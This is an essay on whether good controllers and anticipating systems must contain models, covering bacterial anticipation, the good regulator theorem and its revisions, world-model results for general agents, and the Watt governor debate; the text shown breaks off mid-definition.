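A pursuer that heads for a target's current position may still be able to predict where the target will go. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), the best policy ranges from heading straight for the target's predicted position to moving towards its current one, depending on the penalties in the model. A dog that wants to stay close to a rabbit may run at the rabbit even if it knows exactly where the rabbit is going.

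### Bacteria that prepare for the next condition

When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it warms to 37 degrees at once, but oxygen runs short only later, as the bacterium moves into the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested whether warmth alone triggers the bacterium's response to low oxygen. They raised cultures from 25 to 37 degrees, kept oxygen plentiful, and measured gene activity across the genome. The cells still turned down their genes for oxygen-based respiration. The genome-wide response to warmth correlated with the response to losing oxygen at r = 0.39. The figure was −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress, so a general stress response is unlikely to explain the match.

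The link is evidently not a fixed requirement of the cell's chemistry, as it would be if warm cells could not run those genes at full strength. Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested this by raising a population in an environment that reversed the natural pairing, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after warming and fell 40 minutes after cooling. In this environment, the old response shuts down respiration just before it becomes most useful. Within 100 generations, the correlation had dropped from 0.53 to 0.19 at 16 minutes after warming, and from 0.39 to 0.06 at 44 minutes. Growth in warm, oxygen-rich conditions had risen by more than half.

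In the gut, *E. coli* normally meets lactose before maltose. Amir Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that lactose switched on genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on genes for using lactose. This early activation of the maltose genes weakened in strains that they repeatedly exposed to lactose without maltose. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes a similar one-way pattern in yeast, where stresses from early in fermentation protect the cells against later ones but not the reverse.

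The one-way cases are better evidence of anticipation than the warmth experiment. In that experiment, losing oxygen also switched on genes for coping with heat, although the heat normally comes first. The cell may therefore treat warmth and low oxygen as two signs of being in a gut, rather than treating one as a sign that the other is coming. Anticipation may also be uncommon in bacteria. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* tested 203 pairs of conditions in another species and found two statistically significant candidates. The stronger one probably arose because the bacterium can't tell the protein fragments in gelatin from free amino acids.

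If *E. coli* does anticipate low oxygen, it is unclear what is doing the expecting. Each cell inherits the link between warmth and respiration, and if oxygen does not drop after warming, no known mechanism in the cell compares the actual level with the one it prepared for. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* points out that mammals learn by changing the connections between neurons, and that bacteria, which have no neurons, should need genetic or epigenetic changes instead (epigenetic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without altering their sequence).

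The lineage does correct itself, and in a way that resembles learning from evidence. Suppose that one cell in a thousand lacks the link, and that in each cycle of the reversed environment such cells multiply one and a half times as much as the rest. After 18 cycles they are in the majority. In general, if type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and multiplies by wᵢ, its new share is

pᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ.

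Bayes' rule has the same form, with the probabilities of hypotheses in place of shares and how well each hypothesis fits the evidence in place of growth. But no cell in this example revises anything. The lineage carries a sort of record of which conditions have followed which, but it has no state about whether oxygen is about to fall in this particular gut. The woman who lit her fire had a state about that night and could check it in the morning. In the bacteria, each cell prepares for the change, but correction happens in the lineage.

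One might still say that the cell's response means "oxygen will fall", because that is what selection preserved it for, and on some theories of representation a response's evolved function can determine its meaning. The cell could then be wrong, as it was in the reversed environment. Rosen's definition, though, requires a model as well as a meaningful response. Tagkopoulos and colleagues speak of "internal representations", partly because of simulated organisms that evolved to expect food after either of two signals but not after both together. In the fittest organisms, the delay between signal and response depended largely on how fast one protein broke down. That mechanism is closer to a well-set timer than to a system that works out when food will come.

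### A follower that runs ahead

In *Anticipating chaotic synchronization* (2000), the physicist Henning Voss described a pair of systems in which one appears to copy what the other has not yet done. The driver changes according to some law f, and the follower has the same law plus a correction:

x′(t) = f(x(t))

y′(t) = f(y(t)) + K[x(t) − y(t − τ)].

The follower receives only the driver's present value, x(t), and compares it with its own output from τ seconds ago, y(t − τ). If the follower is now where the driver will be in τ seconds, so that y(t) = x(t + τ), then y(t − τ) = x(t) and the difference between them is zero. The follower's equation then reduces to y′ = f(y), which x(t + τ) satisfies because the driver always follows x′ = f(x). Running τ seconds ahead of the driver is therefore a solution of the follower's equation.

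The follower must also return to this solution after a disturbance, which limits how far ahead it can get. Let δ(t) = y(t) − x(t + τ) be its error. For the simple driver f(x) = ax, the error obeys δ′(t) = aδ(t) − Kδ(t − τ). If a is positive, small differences in the driver grow with time, and the error can die away only if aτ is less than 1, whatever the value of K. For example, if differences grow by a factor of about 2.7 each second, the lead must be shorter than one second.

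Daniel Dubois, who studies the mathematics of anticipation, calls anticipation weak when a system uses a model of its surroundings to predict them, and strong when the anticipation comes from the system's own dynamics. Rosen's definition covers only the weak kind. In *On Strong Anticipation* (2010), Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey use Voss's follower systems as an example of the strong kind and suggest that living things often anticipate this way. On their view, an organism can act ahead of events because of how it is coupled to its environment, and delays in its own feedback help produce the lead.

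The obvious objection is that the follower contains f, the driver's own law, which its builder had to supply. A component that obeys the driver's law and runs ahead of the driver looks very much like a predictive model. If the driver is knocked off course, the follower's recent outputs are wrong about the next τ seconds, and the bracket begins to correct it. The improved version of the delayed heater did much the same. Stepp and Turvey could answer that two pendulums of equal length also obey the same law, and neither contains a model of the other. That is true, but a pendulum doesn't use its likeness to the other one for anything. The follower's exact lead depends on its likeness to the driver, and it generally loses that lead if you give it a different law.

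A stronger reply would be to take f out altogether, leaving

y′(t) = K[x(t) − y(t − τ)].

If the driver rises steadily, x = ct, then a follower that stays d seconds ahead is y = c(t + d). The left side is then c and the right side is Kc(τ − d), so d = τ − 1/K. With τ = 1 second and K = 1.25 per second, the follower is 0.2 seconds ahead, and it settles there by itself because Kτ is less than π/2. Voss later found, in *Signal prediction by anticipatory relaxation dynamics* (2016), that simple followers of this general type can approximately predict smooth signals.

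This follower has no copy of the driver's law, and it would run ahead of a rising tide just as it would run ahead of a warming room. When the trend turns, it overshoots. It models the world as a place where trends continue only in the sense that Kennaway's hammer models the world as a place with nails in it. Yet the follower still compares its past output with what has happened since, and in the improved heater that comparison looked like a test of a forecast. If we deny that the stripped-down follower forecasts, such a comparison can't be enough to make an inner quantity a forecast. How the system arrives at the quantity must matter too, and Rosen takes that part for granted by including a predictive model in the definition.

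## Does good control require a model?

Fifteen years before Rosen's book, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to prove something like what his definition assumes. They called their paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* and thought it showed neurophysiologists what a brain must do to keep an organism alive. If the title is true, a thermostat and a fielder who follows Chapman's rule must either contain models after all or be poor controllers.

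### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In the setting that Conant and Ashby consider, a system is in some state s, which occurs with a fixed probability p(s). A regulator responds to s with an action r, and may choose at random, so its policy is a set of probabilities p(r|s). State and action together determine an outcome, z = ψ(s, r). The regulator succeeds to the extent that the outcomes have low entropy,

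H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more scattered.

Suppose that mild, cold and frosty nights are equally common, and that the woman with the fire knows in the afternoon which kind is coming. The outcome is the temperature of her room at midnight.

| Night | No fire | Small fire | Large fire | Thermostat on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
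| Mild | 20 | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| Cold | 17 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Frosty | 14 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

If a person lights a small fire every night, the temperatures 23, 20 and 17 are equally common, and the entropy of the temperature is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she adjusts the fire to suit each night, the temperature is always 20 and the entropy is zero.

The main step in the proof is a lemma that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the woman gets mild and cold nights right, but on frosty nights tosses a coin to choose between a large fire and a small one. The room is then at 20 with probability 5/6 and at 17 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. She can lower this to zero by always choosing the large fire on frosty nights. In general, if a regulator mixes two outcomes in some state, it could move a little probability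 towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. This makes the distribution more unequal, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.

In a given state, an optimal regulator may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of them doesn't change the outcome, and doing this for every state leaves exactly one action per state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest kind of optimal regulator, and they count it as a model because its actions are the states of the system "as seen through a mapping".

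The thermostat column shows how little this requires. A woman who switches the thermostat on every night gets 20 degrees every time. Her action is a constant function of the state, so she qualifies as a model of the weather even if she has not heard a forecast. The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. If she tosses a coin on frosty nights to choose between the thermostat and a large fire, she does just as well, but her action is no longer a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such cases, calling them "unnecessarily complex". They also admitted that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many possible definitions that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions.

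Low entropy is also a strange measure of success for a heating system, since a thermostat stuck at 30 would score as well as one set to 20. A reader of the forum post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) made this objection, and added that real thermostats fall outside the theorem because the theorem's regulator has no access to the outcome. Conant and Ashby discussed control by error, but thought it primitive because something has to go wrong before the controller acts. They preferred the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Her skin detects the cold, and her brain temperature rises without falling first. Like the woman, the cow acts before the disturbance takes effect, but a reflex from skin to muscle would be enough for that.

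The mathematical physicist John Baez (2016) found the paper's hypotheses and conclusion unclear and wrote out his own guess at its core. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit him and John Wentworth with pointing out that the original paper's proof doesn't establish the claim in its title. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that a regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model, and that the regulator sees the state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

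His first improvement was to give the regulator only some evidence x about the state. The best action then depends on the posterior, P(s|x), the probability of each state given the evidence. An optimal regulator with no needless variation takes the same action whenever two pieces of evidence give the same posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to regulators that minimise entropy. But the post also points out that all these results concern behaviour. They show that a good regulator acts like one that calculates a posterior, but they don't show what happens inside it.

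### What a limited memory has to keep

To learn about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth changed the problem. The regulator first receives evidence x and stores some information, m. Later it receives y, which determines which of many possible "games", or decision problems, it faces. It must then act on m and y alone. Wentworth asked what m would contain if it were as small as possible while still letting the regulator make the best choice in every game.

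Suppose the woman hears the forecast at four and goes out for the evening, leaving a note for a lodger who missed the forecast. That evening the lodger will find something that frost might damage. Protecting it costs c, and leaving it unprotected costs L if frost comes. If the probability of frost is p, the lodger should protect it when c is less than pL, that is, when p is greater than c/L.

What the note must contain depends on the decisions that might come up. Suppose the forecast gives a 10, 30 or 70 per cent chance of frost. If c/L is always 0.5, the lodger should do nothing at 10 or 30 per cent, so two different notes are enough. If c/L may also be 0.2, the woman needs three. If c/L can be anything between 0 and 1, no two probabilities can share a note, because some decision would depend on the difference between them, so the note must contain p itself. If paper is scarce, it should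 contain nothing else, so two bulletins that both give 30 per cent but differ on the wind should produce the same note.

This is a small example of Wentworth's result that the stored summary must match the posterior one to one. The result fails without any one of four assumptions: the regulator makes optimal choices, the information arrives in separate batches, storage is as small as possible, and the games are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one of them. If storage did not have to be minimal, the woman could leave a recording of the whole bulletin. If the lodger could still hear the forecast on the radio, she would not need to leave anything. If the lodger only had to choose reasonably well, "frost likely" would be enough.

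The note is more like an expectation than anything in the delayed heater was. But Wentworth's theorem constrains only what the memory contains, not how those contents were produced. The woman could have worked out the chance of frost from a weather map, or looked up the bulletin on a printed card that pairs each bulletin with a note. She could also leave a red token to mean 30 per cent, since any one-to-one code will do. The memory holds the probabilities of states at the time that matters, and need not include how one state leads to another.

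### Reproducing a disturbance

Control engineers have a more specialised result, the internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976). Its simplest case needs only a room, a heater with no delay, and a draught that takes away 1 degree at every step:

T(k+1) = T(k) + u(k) − 1.

Let e be the gap, 20 − T. With the proportional rule u = 0.5e, the room settles at 18 degrees, where the heater supplies exactly the 1 degree that the draught removes. It cannot do better, because it needs a gap in order to supply any heat. The remedy is to add a stored number m that accumulates the gap:

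u(k) = 0.5e(k) + m(k)

m(k+1) = m(k) + 0.1e(k).

Engineers call m an integrator. It can stop changing only when the gap is zero. At that point m is the heater's whole output, so it must equal 1, matching the heat lost to the draught and cancelling it. If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 2 degrees, the room cools at first, then returns to 20 as m climbs to 2.

"Model" here means a part of the controller that follows the same law as the disturbance. The draught is constant, d(k+1) = d(k), and when the gap is zero the stored number is constant too, m(k+1) = m(k). If the disturbance rose and fell once a day, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period. The controller therefore models the disturbance's pattern over time, but not the room. Nor is m exactly a measurement of the draught, because if the heater delivered only 90 per cent of each command, m would settle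 at 1.11 for the same draught.

Francis and Wonham's proof applies to linear systems that face a known class of disturbances. The controller must bring the error to zero in the long run, even when the room and heater differ slightly from the design. The proof depends heavily on this tolerance for differences. An engineer who knew the draught exactly could do without an integrator and use the rule u = 0.5e + 1, which holds the room at 20. But if the heater then lost a tenth of its power, the room would settle at about 19.8. An ordinary thermostat lets the temperature wander by half a degree. Because it doesn't bring the error to zero, the principle doesn't require it to contain a model.

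The principle also helps explain the version of the delayed heater that allows for a draught. If we gather the five commands in its rule on one side of the equation, their weights are 1, 1, 1, −1.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. So once the room has settled, the commands cancel, whatever the size of the draught, and the equation reduces to T = 20. This cancellation is the integrator, and even engineers who disagree about whether the device makes a forecast could find this kind of model by adding up the weights. The model is very limited, though, since it embodies only the fact that a steady draught stays steady.

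### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start with an agent that is competent at a wide range of tasks. Its environment has finitely many states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state fully, takes a goal as input, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to a charger, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

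The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7. Before its next ten pushes, the robot must signal left or right. It succeeds if it signals left and the door opens at most k times, or if it signals right and the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so a good robot signals right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. Anyone who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

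This works even if the robot isn't especially good. A wrong signal at k = 7 would give it a 0.38 chance of success instead of 0.62, which is 62 per cent of the best possible, and a wrong signal at any other k would reduce its chance by more. A robot that always achieves at least 65 per cent of the best possible must therefore switch at 7 too.

By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, Richens and colleagues recover an estimate P̂ of each probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

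|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, competence at goals of depth 101 determines P to within 0.075, and competence at depth 1,001 determines it to within 0.024. The bound is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 is nearly five times P, so an agent could do well while knowing almost nothing about such events.

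Richens and colleagues also proved that short-sighted agents are exempt. If every goal concerns only the next state, studying even an optimal policy cannot put any limit on the probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. A robot that gets through more often by pushing than by kicking will push, whether pushing works seven times in ten or once in ten. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) connects this exemption to the long-standing problem with Conant and Ashby's theorem, because a constant policy can be enough for immediate control.

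To test the method outside its assumptions, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

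Later work has mostly concerned how much competence it is fair to assume. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal agent that decides from the goal and current state alone cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 at every depth. This is compatible with the result of Richens and colleagues, who assume competence only up to a chosen depth, and the proof doesn't cover agents that remember their progress through a goal. Still, the competence assumption becomes harder to satisfy as depth increases and the error bound tightens. Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, because an agent can succeed with an entirely wrong model of things that don't affect its goals. However, their procedure needs each transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm only what the tester already knows.

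Nayebi limits the agent's average failure instead of requiring competence at every goal. He also considers agents that see only part of the state. An observer may then be unable to recover the environment's probabilities, but the agent's memory must still distinguish any two histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions on the tests it faces, as the lodger's note had to. He adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test.

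*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the recovery still works for agents that choose at random if their failure rate is below one half. Some such limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time, whatever k is. It therefore always does at least half as well as possible, even though it has no information about the door.

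### Robots with no apparent model

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles made of little more than sensors and motors. One has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns left and drives towards the lamp. To someone who doesn't know the wiring, it looks as though the vehicle wants to reach the lamp.

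The roboticist Rodney Brooks built real machines in a similar spirit, using layers of simple controllers that linked sensing to action. He argued that the world is its own best model. Randy Beer, who doubts that internal state amounts to representation, later analysed a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Artificial evolution shaped the agent's small neural network, and the agent tells the shapes apart partly by moving from side to side beneath them.

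Virgo and colleagues list Braitenberg's and Beer's agents among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby, though on their theory an observer can attribute at least a trivial model to any good regulator. If "model" means an internal stand-in for the system that the machine uses to predict what will happen, the examples refute the claim in Conant and Ashby's title, but not their theorem, because a vehicle whose wheel speeds are a function of the light is a model in the theorem's undemanding sense.

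Wentworth's result doesn't apply to the vehicle either, because the lamp is still shining when the wheels turn, so the vehicle has nothing to store. Brooks's slogan is good advice here, because the world can serve as its own model while whatever matters can still be sensed. The woman, however, could not sense the frost at four in the afternoon.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also does not apply to these machines, because it requires an agent that accepts many different goals. Braitenberg's vehicle has no input for a request such as reaching the lamp on at most seven of its next ten attempts. A fielder who follows Chapman's rule runs well for several seconds, but he too pursues only one goal. The rule works under any gravity, so nobody could recover the strength of gravity from it. Beer's agent is a harder case because its network has a changing internal state, but it also has a single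 task, so none of the theorems settles whether that state represents anything.

Brooks claimed much more broadly that all intelligent behaviour could arise without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as ruling out this route to general agents. They show that the policy of any agent with the required competence must contain information about the environment. But Brooks could accept that and still deny that the agent contains anything it consults.

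### Recoverable from the policy, used by the agent

Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. This gap is larger than it may seem, because their proof requires competence at only a small selection of goals, and a lookup table, a stored list of ready-made responses, could supply that competence.

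An environment the size of the one in their experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For each probability, the table needs 11 entries, which give the signal, left or right, for each k from 0 to 10. Another 400 entries give the action to take from each state to reach each other state. The whole table fits into less than three kilobytes. It would choose correctly on every either-or goal with ten attempts, and an observer could recover all 2,000 probabilities from it to a fair approximation. But no part of the table works out what will happen. The observer works that out by finding where the entries switch between left and right and inferring which probability would explain the switch.

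The case that the robot uses a model gets stronger as the range of goals grows. Ten pushes at the door can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of results, and any set of those sequences could be a goal, such as "open on the first push or on the last three". There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such sets, a number with 309 digits. No table could hold an entry for each, so a robot that did well across all of them would need something far more compact. The obvious candidate is a stored figure of about 0.7, with a way of calculating from it. This argument rests on memory size and is not part of the theorem. It makes a working model likely but doesn't rule out some other compact arrangement that nobody has thought of.

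An agent comes under pressure to have a model when it has many possible uses for information that will be gone by the time it matters, and too little memory to store an answer for each use. A wide range of goals is not enough by itself, because an agent with unlimited storage could look up every answer. A small memory is not enough either, since Braitenberg's vehicle manages with two wires. A thermostat is under no pressure to have a model, because it has one task and can sense the temperature whenever it needs to. The woman hears the forecast only once, and may need it for decisions about the fire, the pipes, the seedlings and the drive home.

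Even when a table and a calculating robot behave identically, they differ in what it would take to correct them. If someone oils the door so that it opens nine times in ten, the robot need only revise one number, and its choices about every goal involving the door change accordingly. The table needs a separate correction for each affected entry. Before the oiling, someone who knew only their policies would have inferred the same probability from both.

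## Can any controller be described as having expectations?

An observer can infer the same probability from a robot that calculates and from one that looks up its answers, so it is easier to attribute knowledge to a machine than to find it inside. The Watt steam governor is a good test of how far such attributions can go, because Tim van Gelder presented it in 1995 as a controller that works without any representations. In 2020, three researchers wrote a generative model for the governor and derived its behaviour from the reduction of prediction errors, though they did not believe that the governor contained the model. According to a 2025 theorem, an observer can interpret every successful regulator of a certain general type as having beliefs and updating them.

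### A governor with nothing to compute

A steam engine driving a mill's machinery speeds up when someone disconnects a machine and slows down when someone connects one. James Watt dealt with this by fitting his engines with a governor, a device millers already used in windmills, in 1787 according to *The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004). When the engine is at rest, the governor's two weighted arms hang straight down and the steam valve is fully open. As the flywheel gathers speed, the arms swing outward and start to close the valve through a linkage.

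The speed ω of the flywheel changes according to

I dω/dt = k cos θ − L,

where θ is the angle of the arms, L is the load on the engine, I is the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed, and k is a constant. The arms hang lower at low speeds, where cos θ is larger and the engine drives the wheel harder. The speed stops changing when cos θ = L/k. If L is half of k, the arms settle at 60 degrees. If a heavier load raises L to 0.6k, they settle at about 53 degrees, and the engine runs about 9 per cent slower than before. The governor therefore limits the changes in speed without abolishing them.

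Van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. A separate module could carry out each step and pass its result to the next. Watt's governor has no such sequence, because its arms and valve move together continuously. Van Gelder thought that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into modules usually occur together. He argued that Watt's governor has none of them and that it might be a better guide to how minds work than the digital computer.

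### What the arm angle stands in for

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. The angle of the arms seems to represent the engine's speed in this sense, but he called that intuition misleading and gave four reasons. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, rejects all four.

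On Bechtel's account, representation requires something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on that information. In the governor, the user is the linkage that moves the valve. The linkage cannot use the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt inserted the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use.

Van Gelder's first reason was that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether they use the word. When van Gelder explains that the arms rise as the wheel speeds up and that this closes the valve, he relies on the angle of the arms to stand in for the speed of the wheel. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a psychologist who had always liked van Gelder's argument wrote that Bechtel may be right about this.

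Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why he requires a user. Van Gelder then denied that the two even properly correlate, since the arms lag behind the speed except when the engine is running steadily. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an instrument for detecting radiation leaks has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks because its function is to detect them.

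Van Gelder's deepest reason, in his view, was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thought this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation, which he called "the wrong sort of conceptual tool". Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it also helps to change. Hutson suspects that people resist calling the angle a representation because the arms physically push the valve, whereas we think of representations as supplying information. He proposes that a part is a representation if we can separate the information it carries from the particular way the machine carries it. The governor seems to pass this test, since an electrical speed sensor and a small motor could replace the arms.

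Much of the disagreement seems to be about what a representation has to do. Bechtel requires only that one part of the machine use another as a stand-in. Van Gelder also expects the concept of representation to help explain how the machine works.

Bechtel relies on what the arms are for, which he explains by design or natural selection. A governor that came together by chance would control an engine equally well, but on this view its arms might represent nothing, a consequence Kennaway would have disliked.

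Even if Bechtel is right, he has not shown that the governor has an expectation. If the drive to the spindle slips, the arms droop, the valve opens and the engine races. We can then say that the arms misrepresent the engine's present speed. In normal running, they lag slightly behind the current speed, and nothing about them concerns the future. Bechtel calls their angle a very low-level representation, and he leaves open the possibility that planning for absent things, as the woman did when she lit her fire, needs higher-level representations.

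### Prediction errors in a steam engine

In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) attributed much more to the governor. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what a creature senses and what its generative model predicts. Perception reduces it by changing the creature's estimate, and action by changing the world.

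In their description, the governor is an agent that observes the angle of its arms and acts to keep that angle steady. Engineers would normally say that it uses the angle to steady the speed. Baltieri and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent because the mechanism ties each angle to one speed. They give the governor this generative model:

θ = x + z

dx/dt = −α(x − θ₀) + w.

Here x is a hidden state of the engine that supposedly causes the observed angle, z is noise in the observation, and w is uncertainty about how x changes. θ₀ is the angle at which the engine balances its load, and α sets how quickly x should return to it.

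Let μ be the governor's supposed estimate of x, and μ′ its estimate of how fast x is changing. Active inference requires the agent to minimise a quantity called variational free energy, which in this case is approximately

F = ½[p(θ − μ)² + q(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²] + a term that depends only on p and q.

The first squared error is between the observed angle and the estimate, and the second is between the estimated rate of change and the rate the model predicts. The weights p and q, called precisions, are the inverses of the variances of z and w, so a noisier source of information counts for less.

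If μ′ is zero, F is lowest when the estimate is a weighted average of the observed angle and the balance angle:

μ = (pθ + qα²θ₀) / (p + qα²).

Suppose the balance angle is 60 degrees, the arms are at 64, and both precisions are 1. With α = 0, the estimate is 64, the same as the observation. With α = 1, it is 62, and with α = 10, it is about 60.04.

The agent also acts to reduce F, according to

da/dt = −κ (∂θ/∂a) p (θ − μ),

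where a is the action, κ is a learning rate, and ∂θ/∂a is how much the angle changes with the action. To get from here to the steam engine, Baltieri and colleagues make two assumptions.

They first assume that α is very large. The estimate then goes almost at once to θ₀ and stays there, so θ₀ can replace μ in the rule for action. Their second assumption fixes the remaining constants. They set p to k/I, κ to 1 and ∂θ/∂a to sin θ₀, which gives

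da/dt = −(k/I) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀).

The ordinary equation for the flywheel takes the same form when the arms are close to the balance angle. There, cos θ is approximately cos θ₀ − sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀), and k cos θ₀ cancels the load L, leaving

dω/dt = −(k/I) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀).

The two equations match if the agent's action corresponds to the engine's speed. An agent that minimises its prediction errors therefore behaves like the steam engine near equilibrium.

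The first assumption makes the word "prediction" much less interesting, because the governor's estimate remains at 60 degrees however long the arms stay at 64. The "expected" angle is then a set point, and the prediction error is the ordinary error of feedback control. The woman with the fire expects frost but aims at 20 degrees, and a new forecast could change what she expects without changing what she wants. In the governor, one number is both the expectation and the goal. It is also an odd number for the governor to expect, because it depends on the load, which no part of the governor measures separately. Connecting another machine to the engine lowers the balance angle from 60 degrees to 53 before the arms have moved.

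The engine's behaviour does not require the first assumption. Suppose α = 1, the two precisions are equal, and the estimate adjusts much faster than the action. The estimate then always lies halfway between the observed angle and θ₀, so the prediction error is half the gap between them. Doubling κ compensates for this and gives the same equation for the engine. Measurements of the engine's speed therefore can't tell us whether to prefer the original description, in which the governor ignores the evidence and sticks to its expectation, or the new one, in which it compromises between the two.

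The second assumption is a choice of constants that makes the equations match. It implies that a heavier flywheel makes the governor's observations less precise, which is strange because the wheel's weight doesn't affect how accurately the arms register its speed. Other controllers would fit just as well with other constants. For example, the integrator that dealt with the draught changed its stored number by a tenth of the gap at every step, and we could describe it as expecting 20 degrees and acting on its prediction errors. Baltieri and Buckley had already treated PID control in a similar way. PID control is the standard method in industry, and it combines an integrator with two other responses to the gap.

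In a footnote, Baltieri and colleagues remark that one might as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment that it observes and controls. The equation they recovered is, after all, the engine's. They suggest that an asymmetry in how two systems interact might show which is the agent, but leave the question for later work. Until someone answers it, we can't tell from the equations which half of the machine is supposed to have expectations.

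Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The terms z and w express an observer's uncertainty, and the large value of α is the observer's assumption, so nobody could find them by taking the governor apart. They compare this with Coulomb's law, which physicists use to calculate the force between two electrons. It would be strange to explain the law by saying that each electron works out its distance from the other and then applies the right force. In their view, a generative model is a useful tool for an observer, partly because it connects results from control theory, neuroscience and physics.

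They are right about the governor. They also argue that treating generative models as internal models that brains use is misleading, and that the evidence for such models is often merely consistent with them. The governor shows why consistency is not enough, since its behaviour is also consistent with a generative model. But this does not show that every system is like the governor. A computer that runs a Kalman filter stores an estimate and its uncertainty, and a technician could read both from its memory without making a category mistake.

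### Beliefs for every good regulator

The description of the governor depended on constants that Baltieri and colleagues chose for one machine. Virgo, Baltieri and colleagues proved a general result that needs no such tuning. They wanted to replace Conant and Ashby's theorem with one that would hold for every good regulator, including robots that seem to have no model.

In their setting, time passes in steps and nothing happens at random. The regulator's internal state x determines its action, r(x). The environment, in state y, responds to the action by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading s. The regulator then moves to a new internal state, u(x, s). Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the result to systems with randomness.

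An observer chooses a good set, G, which contains every combination of regulator state and environment state that counts as success. For a thermostat, G might contain all the combinations in which the room is comfortable, and for an animal, those in which its body temperature is safe. A regulating set, R, is a non-empty part of G that the system never leaves once it is inside. The regulator is good if at least one regulating set exists. It need not succeed from every starting point, since even a good thermostat can't make a room comfortable if it is already far too hot.

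The observer then needs an interpretation map. For each internal state x, the map gives a set B(x) of environment states that the regulator supposedly considers possible, without assigning them probabilities. The observer interprets the regulator as certain if B(x) contains one state and as completely ignorant if it contains every state. If B(x) were empty, no state of the world could make the regulator's supposed beliefs true.

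Not every such map is acceptable, because the beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Imagine someone who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set B. She takes an action a and gets a reading s. She works out where each state in B would have led and discards any that would have produced a different reading. Call what remains update(B, a, s). She may then forget some of what she has learned and consider more states possible, but she may not rule out any state that her reasoning left open. An interpretation map is consistent if, for every x and s,

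update(B(x), r(x), s) ⊆ B(u(x, s)),

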